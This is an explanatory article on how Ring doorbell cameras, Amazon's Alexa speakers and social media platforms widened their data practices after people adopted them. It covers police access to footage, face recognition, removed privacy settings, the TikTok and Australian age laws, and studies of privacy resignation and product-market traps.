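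| Subpoena to Ring | No | Account details such as name, address and billing, but no video | Usually before Ring complies |
| Search warrant to Ring | No | Account details and any video that Ring can open | Usually before Ring complies |
| Emergency request to Ring | No | Video, if Ring agrees that there is imminent danger | Usually afterward |

Ring does not warn the owner if the law forbids it or if there are clear signs that someone used the product illegally. It also objects to demands it considers too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

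Since 2021, Ring owners have been able to switch on end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys only on their own devices. Ring then has no readable video to give the police, though they can still serve a legal order on the owner. Most features that rely on Ring's computers don't work in this mode, including video search and face recognition. When Markey asked Amazon in 2022 to make end-to-end encryption the default, the company answered that it might not be right for every customer.

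Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a compromise the company announced in August 2026. Each camera encrypts its video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring keeps a copy of the keys for 24 hours to run features such as video search, then deletes it. If the owner later wants Ring to process an old clip, her app temporarily shares the key with Ring for that task. A Ring spokesperson confirmed to Gizmodo that a warrant for video under the new system would yield account details and encrypted files (*Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*). The system began to reach customers in September 2026 and will become the default worldwide. Until an owner receives it, a warrant served on Ring works as before, unless she has turned on end-to-end encryption.

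### New uses for cameras already on the wall

*Extension of use*, often called function creep, means using an installed product for a purpose other than the one its buyers had in mind. Police requests for video were an early example, and they needed little change to the camera itself. Newer examples come through software. A Ring camera depends on the company's servers and has no offline mode, which Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* describes as a significant limitation compared with several rivals. The company can therefore add features to a doorbell installed years ago, much as makers of voice assistants can change the devices' settings after the sale.

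Ring introduced Search Party in 2025 to find lost dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the app, nearby outdoor Ring cameras use AI to search their owners' recordings for it. If a camera finds a likely match, its owner gets an alert with a picture of the dog and the footage, and decides whether to tell the neighbor. A companion feature, Fire Watch, looks for smoke and flames when a wildfire is close. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, Search Party is available on all Ring doorbells and outdoor cameras in the United States and the United Kingdom.

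Ring's Familiar Faces feature recognizes people, so an alert can read "Chris at Front Door" instead of mentioning only a person, and the owner can pull up all her recordings of Chris. Ring launched the feature in the United States and Canada in December 2025 and later in Britain. It works on the newest cameras and many older ones, including the second-generation Video Doorbell, for owners with a suitable paid plan, according to Ring's *Familiar Faces*.

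The two features have different defaults:

| Feature | Default | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search Party and Fire Watch | On | Turn them off, for all cameras or one at a time, and refuse to share any match |
| Notices of police requests | On | Turn them off or ignore them |
| Sound recording (as of 2022) | On | Turn it off |
| Familiar Faces | Off | Turn it on |
| End-to-end encryption | Off | Turn it on and lose some features |

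Ring has a practical reason to treat dogs and faces differently. A search for a dog works only if most nearby cameras take part, and few owners would turn the feature on themselves. Face recognition is useful to a household even if no neighbor uses it. Turning it on for everyone would also be legally risky in places where companies need people's consent before analyzing their faces.

Defaults can also change. When asked to promise that Familiar Faces would always stay off unless the owner turned it on, Ring (2025) replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces". Amazon gave Markey similarly noncommittal answers in 2022. When he asked it to commit to never adding voice recognition, it said that Ring did not "currently" offer it. When he asked it to make several of its promises permanent, including never letting federal or immigration agencies request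 recordings, it said that Ring stood by the commitments it had made around the audit. A company has understandable reasons not to bind itself forever, but a buyer who accepts the camera as it is today has no assurance about what it will do in three years.

### The advertisement and the backlash

Most people learned about Search Party from a 30-second Super Bowl commercial in February 2026, in which a network of cameras finds a lost dog. Many viewers saw a surveillance system, and critics, including Markey, said the same network could one day search for people. Ring already had both parts of such a system, a search across a neighborhood's cameras and face recognition within a single owner's account, but had not combined them. Amazon says that face data stays private to the account and that it never shares the data.

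The backlash fell on a different project, Ring's planned link with Flock Safety. Flock sells cameras that read license plates, log the time and place, and alert police when a car on a watch list goes by. In October 2025 Ring (2025) had announced that departments using Flock's software would also be able to send Community Requests. The two companies cancelled the plan on February 12, 2026, within days of the game. Ring (2026) explained that the link "would require significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It had never gone live, and no customer's video had reached Flock.

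Accounts differ on whether the backlash caused the cancellation. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock and that Ring's announcement did not mention the commercial. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) didn't cite public anger either, and attributed the decision to what would best serve each company's customers. Gizmodo treated the cancellation as a response to the backlash, and Senator Markey's office (2026) credited both the backlash and the senator's years of oversight. The timing makes it hard to believe that the backlash played no part. Ring may also have found it easy to give way because no one was using the planned integration yet.

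Flock lost the partnership, and in March Fortune (2026) reported that cities were also ending their arrangements with the company, after a commercial for another company's product had made people wary of Flock's camera network. Residents alarmed by license-plate readers can ask the city council to cancel the contract for them, but people alarmed by Ring have no such body to ask, because the customers are their neighbors.

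Some of those customers left on their own initiative. In *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?*, Kenney (2026) reported in June that users were starting to remove their cameras, but there is no public count of how many did.

Ring kept its main channel for police requests after the protests. In the statement that ended the Flock plan, it described Community Requests as "a core feature" of its mission, and it was still running the program with Axon in August 2026. The number of police departments on Ring's service reached 2,723 by November 2025, 26 percent more than in July 2022, even though Ring had retreated in 2024. In September 2026, Ring also launched Ring Neighbours, a British version of its app for local alerts. The app is free, and people can use it without owning a Ring device (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*).

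### Homes, clips and burglaries

It is hard to say how many homes have these cameras. Markey wrote in 2022 that Ring had passed 10 million users (Route Fifty, *Lawmaker questions community doorbell surveillance*, 2022). The United States has about 130 million households, so even if every user had lived in a separate American home, about one home in thirteen would have had a Ring camera. The figure is four years old and leaves out other brands. Half the houses on some streets may have a camera, but these numbers do not show that this is typical of the country.

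There is even less evidence on how often owners share video. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, Providence police posted a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbors had sent 168 videos. Ring says that one video revealed a new witness, who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle. The company did not say how many owners received the request, so outsiders cannot calculate the share who responded. Owners also had an unusually strong reason to respond while a gunman was at large, and Ring chose this example to defend the feature.

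Even when few owners share their video, the police can often get the footage they want, because they rarely need most owners to agree. Suppose that ten cameras recorded a man walking down a street and that each owner, deciding independently, has a 20 percent chance of sharing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the police have about an 89 percent chance of getting video of him. The right to refuse protects an owner's own footage well but does little for the man who was recorded, and it does less for him as the number of cameras grows.

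Doorbell cameras clearly help to solve some crimes, but the evidence that they prevent crime is weaker. In Coon Rapids a thief stole a 150-pound wooden eagle from a man's yard, and somebody returned it hours after the police posted the doorbell picture online. Arcadia reported 25 percent fewer residential burglaries in the year after its subsidy program began, but that figure covers one city for one year, with no similar city for comparison, and the city's own police analyst said it was hard to know how much of the drop was due to Ring. Garland (2026), in *Studies Show Video Doorbells Might Not Be As Effective As You Think*, reports that studies have questioned whether the cameras reduce crime. Owners may value them for other reasons. One raffle winner in Wolcott liked getting a short video when his daughter came home from school.

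### Whose consent counts

Ring's cameras also film visitors, couriers and people walking past, who never accepted its terms. In 2022 Markey objected that the doorbells recorded pictures and sound beyond the owner's property and so threatened people's right to "assemble, move, and converse without being tracked".

In October 2025 Markey asked Amazon how it would obtain informed consent from everyone on whom the cameras used face recognition. Amazon (2025) replied that customers agree to follow the law, and that the app reminds them the law may require consent. It gave the same answer when asked how people approaching a door would find out about the face recognition. Anyone who wanted a recording deleted, it said, should contact the camera's owner. This makes the owner responsible for getting a courier's consent, though the owner may not be home and has little reason to ask.

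One can reasonably argue that owners should decide whether their doorbells recognize faces. People have always been able to recognize who is at their own door, and a visitor has little reason to object if the host knows who she is. The technology's short range supports this argument. Ring's ordinary high-definition cameras recognize faces at about 6 feet and its sharper ones at up to 9 to 13 feet, so most people on the sidewalk are too far away to be recognized, though they can still be filmed.

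The case is weaker for people who come to the door because it is their job. A courier can't skip every house with a camera, so for her the owner's free choice has much the same effect as an employer's order to accept face recognition at work. The software also keeps more than a host would remember, because it adds every face it detects clearly to the owner's library, named or not. Amazon told Markey that it removes unnamed faces after 30 days, but according to Ring's help page, the 30 days run from the last time the camera recognized the person. A courier who comes every week would therefore stay in the library as long as she kept the route. If the owner deletes her face, the camera adds it again on her next visit.

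Some governments have decided that the filmed person's consent matters. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon, and attributes this to legislation there. EFF argues that the feature has to take faceprints, the measurements that software uses to tell faces apart, from people who never agreed to it. It also argues that the feature's absence from Illinois and Texas strongly suggests it could not survive legal scrutiny there.

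These laws treat taking a faceprint as the point where inconvenience becomes harm. An owner in Chicago may still film her porch and answer police requests, but she cannot have the camera name her visitors, even if all of them would agree. Ring chose to leave the feature out there rather than build a way to ask for their consent. A rule that requires consent from people who are not customers can work as a ban, even for households that would have used the feature harmlessly.

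### Did adoption lower resistance?

Opposition to police use of Ring persisted as the cameras spread. In 2019 a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union called the police partnerships "an unmitigated disaster" for privacy, and criticism preceded Ring's changes in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The largest reaction came last, when the cameras were most common, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply got used to them. However, the critics may mostly be people who never bought a camera, and nobody seems to have surveyed owners both before and after they bought one. Part 2 of the claim, that adopters come to resist less, therefore remains untested here.

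This case is better described as one of delay. In 2018 a buyer could judge a doorbell only by what it did at her own door. Searching cameras across the whole neighborhood became possible, and worth objecting to, only after enough of her neighbors had bought one too. By then the cameras were already installed. Objectors could stop a planned link with Flock, but Ring could still bring back police requests within two years of closing the old tool. The product has grown more intrusive, but its new encryption also benefits owners who would rather not share video, because police with a warrant will get less from Ring than they could in 2019.

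The firmest limit on Ring was the biometric privacy law that Illinois passed in 2008, before Ring had sold any doorbells. When Ring added face recognition to its cameras seventeen years later, it did not offer the feature in Illinois, so people there did not need a Super Bowl commercial to alert them or a campaign to stop it.

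## Voice assistants whose terms change after purchase

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo or Google Home, is a loudspeaker with microphones and software, called a voice assistant, that answers spoken commands. Amazon released the first Echo in November 2014. By 2022 about 35 percent of American adults owned a smart speaker, according to National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022). The speakers depend on the maker's servers, as Ring's doorbells do, so the maker can change what happens to an owner's recordings years after the sale. Amazon did this openly in 2025, when it removed a privacy setting that some owners were using.

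### Where a spoken command goes

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, described how the speakers handle a command. With the company's storage and review added, the steps are:

1. The microphones run all the time, and the device itself checks the sound for a wake word such as "Alexa".
2. When it detects the wake word, it sends the command that follows to the company's servers.
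3. The servers work out what the owner wants and send back an answer. The company may keep the recording.
4. Someone working for the company may listen to a sample of recordings to correct the software's mistakes.
5. The owner can look up her recordings in an app and delete them.

Echo speakers still listen constantly for the wake word but don't record constantly, as McClure (2026) explained in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*. But a speaker can mistake another sound for the wake word and transmit a conversation that nobody meant it to hear.

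Smart speaker owners can mute the microphones with a button, but they cannot see what happens on the servers. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners about recordings picked at random from their own devices. Almost half had not known that the company was keeping the recordings. They chose to buy a speaker, but they can hardly have meaningfully agreed to the storage.

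### Human reviewers and children's recordings

In 2019 journalists revealed that people at Amazon, Google and Apple listened to some voice assistant recordings. Contractors checking Siri, Apple's assistant, had heard medical details and couples having sex. Most owners had not known about the reviewers, although the companies had not changed their terms. Apple suspended the reviews and later resumed them only for users who opted in. Amazon continued them and let owners opt out, so the recordings of owners who missed the news could still be reviewed.

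People seem to object more to human listeners than to software. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a July 2026 survey of American adults who use AI assistants, respondents put the highest price on keeping humans, rather than AI models, out of their conversations.

Regulators took longer to act than journalists. In 2019 several consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, to investigate how Amazon handled children's data. The FTC announced its case on May 31, 2023. According to EPIC (2023), a privacy group, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their voice recordings and locations indefinitely, even when a profile was inactive. The FTC said Amazon had not been fully truthful with parents about their ability to have this information deleted. Amazon answered that it required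 parents' consent, let them delete recordings, and had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, as the Justice Department announced in *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. That is at most about $31 per child's profile. The settlement also required Amazon to delete inactive children's profiles, tell users about the lawsuit, and stop using data to improve its products after a customer had asked to have that data deleted. The case relied partly on a children's privacy law that Congress passed in 1998, sixteen years before the first Echo. Illinois's faceprint law similarly predated Ring's doorbells. American adults have no equivalent federal privacy law, though the FTC can act when a company breaks its promises to them.

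### The setting that Amazon removed

On March 14, 2025, Amazon emailed Alexa speaker owners who used the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting that it would stop working on March 28. The setting let the speaker process most commands itself. The blog post *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* noted that some audio still went to Amazon, including calls, messages and the recordings that taught Alexa to recognize a voice.

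| Owner's choice | Did an ordinary command's audio go to Amazon? | Did Amazon keep it? | From March 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save recordings | Yes | Yes | Still available |
| Don't save recordings | Yes | No, it deleted the audio after processing | Still available, but without voice recognition of individual users |
| Do not send recordings | No | It had none to keep | Gone |

Amazon moved the affected owners to the "don't save" setting, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon tied the change to new generative AI features that run on its servers. *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* (Shibu, 2025) said owners had to let Amazon listen or give up Alexa. This is a little harsh, since Amazon promised to delete the audio. But under the old setting, the audio of ordinary commands stayed in the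 owner's home, so owners didn't need that promise. Now they had to trust Amazon to keep it, though the company had recently settled a case about its handling of deletion requests.

Less than 0.03 percent of customers used the setting, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Other owners may still have cared where their recordings went, because only three Echo models had the option, and the blog post's author owned one of them without knowing about it. The setting's obscurity also made it easy to remove, because few people would notice.

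Echo owners got two weeks' notice of the change by email and could only accept it or stop using Alexa. They had no equivalent of the Dutch senate's vote on smart meters.

### An assistant that remembers and shops

The new features belong to Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on generative AI. Amazon (2026) said in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa and talking to it two to three times more than before. Alexa+ reached Japan on October 29. Early access is free. After that, the service will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

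*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a report from the Japanese launch event, describes an Amazon manager asking Alexa+ to check a calendar, put a raincoat in her shopping cart and book a restaurant table for four. Alexa+ also remembers users' preferences. It gained payment options in July 2026 (Wilmot, *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, 2026) and could book holidays by October (Wilmot, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, 2026). Google began replacing its older assistant on home speakers with its Gemini AI in late 2025.

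Amazon has also released new devices that collect more data. One Echo speaker has a camera that can recognize a cereal box and help its owner reorder it. Bee, a wearable, turns the wearer's conversations into summaries and reminders and can connect to Alexa+. Amazon (2026) says Bee's audio is deleted after processing. People who buy these devices choose them knowing what they do, although their friends and guests have not agreed to the data collection. By contrast, a software update can turn a speaker bought for timers in 2019 into a shopping assistant without a new purchase.

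An assistant's memory may also make it harder to replace. An owner who uses her speaker only for timers can switch to a kitchen timer. If it stores her family's calendar, favorite restaurants and usual groceries, a rival assistant would need all of that information again. Prime members who switch would also give up their free subscription to Alexa+.

### Do owners come to mind less?

The best-known early study doesn't answer this question, but it shows how owners justified their choice. In 2017 Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 smart speaker owners, who also kept a diary for a week, and 17 people who had considered a speaker and decided against it. Some of the non-owners saw no use for one, and others distrusted the companies. The owners had few privacy concerns. Some thought they were too uninteresting to spy on, or that no company could store so much audio. They rarely used the mute button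 or looked at their recordings. They mostly trusted the companies, and the researchers thought this was largely because they had to in order to use the speaker.

If owning a speaker makes people need to trust its maker, adoption could lower resistance. But trusting people may also be more likely to buy one. The July 2026 survey of AI assistants found the same link between use and trust but could not show which caused the other.

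Two small German studies followed people over time. In *Data Privacy Concerns Using mHealth Apps and Smart Speakers*, Schroeder (2022) lent Alexa speakers to ten people aged 46 to 70 for six months and interviewed them before and after. Several initially described the constant listening as spying. Afterward nobody used that word, and nobody had stopped using the speaker because of privacy, yet eight of the ten had privacy concerns and six expressed some form of resignation. In *Only If It Affects Me!*, Haug, Lanza and Gewald (2021) observed 24 people for six months and deliberately gave them three reasons to worry about privacy. Privacy was a bigger barrier to adopting a speaker than to continuing to use it. Participants said they would quit only if something happened to them personally, and they dismissed news of leaks elsewhere.

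This is the best evidence so far that owners grow used to the speakers, but it is weak. Lanza worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, and neither appears to have had a comparison group without a speaker. People can also stop saying "spying" because they have learned how the wake word works, because they like the device, or because it feels awkward to describe something in their own living room that way.

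Larger surveys do not show a general decline in concern. National Public Media, which sells sponsorship for the American broadcaster NPR, compared owners in 2017 and 2022. Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) gives the results:

| Share of owners who agreed | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| It bothers them that the speaker is always listening | 38% | 47% |
| They worry that hackers could use it | 48% | 52% |
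| They worry that the government could listen through it | 48% | 43% |

The respondents were different people each year. The first buyers may have been unusually relaxed about privacy, so concern would rise as more cautious people bought speakers, even if nobody changed their mind. The people who minded most may also have thrown their speakers out and so dropped out of the survey. *A Survey Investigating Usage of Virtual Personal Assistants* (Dubiel, Halvey and Azzopardi, 2018), an older study of 118 people, found that frequent users were more satisfied than infrequent users but just as concerned about privacy.

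No study shows that owning a smart speaker makes people less likely to resist when its terms later change. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) found little data on how use changes beyond a few months. Researchers could test convincingly whether ownership reduces resistance by giving speakers to a random half of a group, following everyone for years, and recording who objects when the terms change.

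### Giving up without agreeing

Owners who stop complaining about new terms may still object to them. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use "digital resignation" to describe what happens when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that ordinary corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, alone or together. Resignation could therefore help entrench a product even if nobody came to like its terms.

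The strongest evidence that this happens comes from smartphones. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed the same Chinese users in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four rounds, 20 went through the same three stages. At first they accepted data requests as necessary for an app to work. Later they noticed, for example, that something they had looked at in one app was advertised in another, and they began to switch off permissions or delete their search history. By the end they were more worried than ever but did much less to protect their data.

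In 2014, one participant thought it was reasonable for a phone to have access to photos and audio. By 2020 they were turning off important permissions, and in 2023 they reported doing "basically nothing" because they thought the problem could not be solved. Another started typing sensitive questions to an AI instead of speaking them, but soon stopped after deciding that one less voice message made no difference. Three participants kept protecting themselves and found it exhausting. One had never cared about privacy, and another had thought the problem was hopeless from the start.

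In these interviews, participants took less action while their concern rose. This pattern is more credible because the researchers compared what people said at the time instead of relying on their memories. But everyone in the study used a phone, so it cannot show how their attitudes would have changed without one. Four rounds of questions about privacy may also have made them more worried. A few apps in China combine messaging, payments, transport and identity checks, so giving them up is far harder than unplugging a speaker. Meng and colleagues think this may have strengthened participants' sense of powerlessness.

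### The case that owners got a good deal

A basic speaker is easy to give up, so many owners probably keep theirs because they like it. In *Smart speakers research*, a study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the vast majority of participants were positive about the devices. They liked the hands-free control, and some valued the companionship or the help with a disability. Their most common complaint was that the speaker misunderstood them or failed to respond. In the 2022 American survey, 86 percent of owners agreed that speakers made life more convenient.

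Much of what people do with smart speakers is fairly harmless. Music and looking up information were the top uses in research described in the University of Florida's *Smart Speakers Require Smart Management*. Someone who asks only for songs and timers reveals little and can reasonably accept weaker privacy terms. Some owners lose interest. In a 2022 survey, 21 percent of owners used their speaker less than in the first month and 44 percent used it more, but the survey left out people who had got rid of theirs. Nine former owners in Germany told researchers that the speaker had been a handy gadget they did not quite trust.

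Owners also resist in ways that do not appear in sales figures. In a study of homes in Saudi Arabia, some owners unplugged, muted or avoided their voice assistants (*Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, 2025). In focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), young users worried about saved recordings and had trouble finding the privacy settings.

Owners may object more when they can see where their data goes. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 people who saw the actual data traffic from their smart home devices and another 132 who saw simulated reports. In both groups, people whose expectations were met were more satisfied, and satisfied people were more inclined to keep using the device. In the larger group, those most concerned about data collection were more willing to block some of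 the traffic. Blocking lets an owner keep the device while refusing part of what it does, much as Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting did until the company removed it.

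## Social media that many of its users wish did not exist

When someone leaves a social media platform, her friends stay behind and go on making plans there. If she unplugs a smart speaker because she dislikes its new terms, it makes no difference to her whether her friends keep theirs. More than five billion people use social media, typically for over two hours a day, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*. In an experiment with American students, many users would have given up money to have everyone at their university leave TikTok or Instagram at the same time, even though such heavy use would normally suggest that people benefit from a product.

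The economists who ran the experiment call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others use it, though they would prefer that it did not exist. *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls such goods "Barbies".

### How someone ends up on a platform she dislikes

Suppose a student is happiest when no platform exists, and her well-being, measured in dollars, is then zero. As her classmates join, she misses jokes and invitations, and her well-being falls by $1 for each percentage point of classmates on the platform while she stays off it. If she joined, it would instead fall by $40 for wasted time, however many others were there, plus 20 cents per percentage point, because a busier platform takes up more of her attention. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern the economists describe.

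| Classmates on the platform | Her well-being if she stays off | Her well-being if she joins | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$40 | Stay off |
| 25% | −$25 | −$45 | Stay off |
| 50% | −$50 | −$50 | Either |
| 80% | −$80 | −$56 | Join |

She joins once more than half of her classmates have. When 80 percent are on the platform, she is $24 better off than if she had held out, but $56 worse off than before the platform existed. If a researcher asked how much she would need to be paid to quit alone, she would say $24, which would suggest that the platform benefits her. If asked what she would pay for everyone to quit, she would say $56. The answers differ because the first compares using the platform with being left out of it, and the second compares using it with nobody using it.

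According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the people who join a platform while it is still small are typically those who really like it. As the platform grows, more of its users are people who joined to avoid missing out. This doesn't require users to be addicted or misinformed, or the company to change its terms after they sign up, as Amazon did with Alexa.

The trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who stay off their platforms, because this can attract users even if the product doesn't improve. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and that X blocks them from reading full threads.

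### What students would take, or give up, to leave

The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, and the *American Economic Review* published the results in December 2025 as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025). The main samples were 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 272 users of map apps, 336 students who did not use TikTok and 25 who did not use Instagram. They attended 365 American universities.

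The draft that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) released before publication explains how the payment questions worked. Users considered deactivating their accounts for four weeks in three situations:

1. **Leaving alone.** How much would a student need to be paid to deactivate her account if nobody else at her university did?
2. **Leaving when others are asked to.** How much would she need if the researchers had also offered money to all the other participating students at her university?
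3. **Everyone leaving.** If she could decide for all the participating students at her university, including herself, would she have them all deactivate or all stay? The researchers would pay the others whatever they required.

To find each student's price, the researchers gave her a series of choices, such as keeping her account or deactivating it for $100. If she accepted, the next offer was lower, and if she refused, it was higher, until they had narrowed her price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw a random offer, and if the researchers picked her for the study, she would get that offer only if it was above her price. This gave her a reason to answer honestly, because a student who would leave for $40 but held out for $100 would miss a deal she wanted if the computer offered $70.

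In the last situation, a student who wanted everyone to leave had to say whether she would still want that if keeping the accounts came with a payment to her. So when the article describes users as willing to pay, it means they would turn down money.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
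| Average amount they would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share placing a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone leave. These figures imply that being left out for four weeks would cost the user about $79. Students who didn't use TikTok, and so really were left out, would pay a similar amount, $65 on average, to have the others leave. The higher figure for users makes sense, because the people who would mind being left out most are the most likely to have joined.

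The evidence for Instagram is weaker. Fewer than half of its users placed a negative value on it, and the median user valued its existence at about $10. The average value is negative because some of the users who wanted it gone gave it large negative values.

The last two rows of the table also differ in opposite directions for TikTok and Instagram. Many TikTok users may have wanted a month's break at their own university without wanting the app abolished. Instagram users may have preferred abolition to a campus-wide break because a break would cut them off from friends elsewhere. The exact shares clearly depend on how the researchers asked the question.

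Students might have answered this way because they dislike phones or big technology companies. To check, the researchers asked other students about Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. These students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without them. This makes a general dislike of technology an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out disapproval of social media in particular, since a student might want her classmates off TikTok for their own good.

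The researchers also asked users why they stayed on platforms they wished would disappear. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. Other motives, such as entertainment, mattered more on TikTok, as might be expected given that what people see there depends less on their friends.

The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave the platform even when the researchers were asking everyone else to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy being among the few with access. If so, getting a group to agree to quit may not be enough, because each member would be tempted to come back.

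### How far the result reaches

Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users invited to join the deactivation study agreed to take part. Those who refused probably like the platforms more than those who agreed, so the results are weak evidence about the average student. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

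The participants were students, with an average age of 21, and 72 percent of the users were women. Older adults may worry less about missing out. The study also covered only four weeks. If a platform disappeared for good, people might find better ways to keep in touch, or move to another platform and fall into the same trap. Each student was deciding only about her own university, so people elsewhere would have stayed on the platform. This probably led the study to understate how much some students would value getting rid of it entirely.

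A more serious problem is that the mass deactivation never happened. The researchers had said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they recruited too few at every one. They concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". In the Instagram survey, students put the chance that it would go ahead at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more. But any one student was very unlikely to be the person who decided for everyone. A skeptic could say that a student risked almost nothing by expressing disapproval of TikTok, whereas she shows that she values it every time she opens the app.

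The experiment is still the most direct evidence so far for the part of the claim about end states, because it shows that some people have ended up, by their own choices, with something they would pay to undo. It does not show that adopting the platforms lowered their resistance. Nobody asked the students what they thought before they joined, and many evidently still minded the platforms.

### TikTok's users and the 2024 law

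When the United States came close to banning TikTok, the company treated its users as allies, although its student users might be expected to welcome a ban if 60 percent of them would rather everyone left the platform.

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app could be fined up to $5,000 per user. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok said it had 170 million users in the United States.

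On March 7, 2024, as a House committee prepared to vote on the bill, the app showed users a message warning of a shutdown and urging them to call Congress. Users who entered their ZIP code got their representative's number. The calls overwhelmed some offices, but the committee approved the bill the same day, 50 to 0. Some members said the campaign demonstrated the power they were worried about. The full House passed the bill six days later, 352 to 65, and an amended version became law the following month.

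The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The next evening TikTok went dark in the United States, showing users a message that President-elect Donald Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. The app came back about half a day later, with a new message crediting him. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the pause several times that year. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

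In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX hold 15 percent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent that counts as foreign control under the law. It also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture.

The users' calls failed to persuade Congress, so any influence they had was on the president. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he joined it during his 2024 campaign and later credited it with helping him among young voters. He also had other reasons to delay, including trade talks with China. Public support for a ban also fell, from 50 percent of American adults in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center polls. That is some evidence that users became a constituency, but the polls included people who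 never used the app, some of whom may have stopped paying attention to the issue.

The calls to Congress don't contradict the experiment, because the callers were probably not typical users. Someone who earns a living on TikTok has far more reason to call than a student who would pay $24 to see it gone. The law would also have removed only one platform, so a student whose friends all moved to Instagram would still be in a trap.

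Users kept the app, but its ownership changed a year after the legal deadline, roughly as the law had required. Their support seems to have protected access to the app better than it protected the company that owned it.

In 2024 Brazil's supreme court also imposed a ban that applied to adults, blocking X nationwide for more than a month and threatening to fine people who got around the block. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) studied politically engaged users and found that they responded very differently depending on their politics. A platform's users may therefore split along party lines instead of defending it together.

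### Australia's minimum age

Australia has restricted several platforms at once, but only for children. Since December 10, 2025, social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts, even with a parent's permission. The rule covers Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Threads, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, *Why Bans Fail*, 2026).

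The companies cut off about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. That is nearly one account for every Australian under 16, including babies, so many children must have had several accounts or ones they no longer used. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year.

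Surveys of children show a much smaller effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared answers from before the law with answers from about three months after it took effect. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

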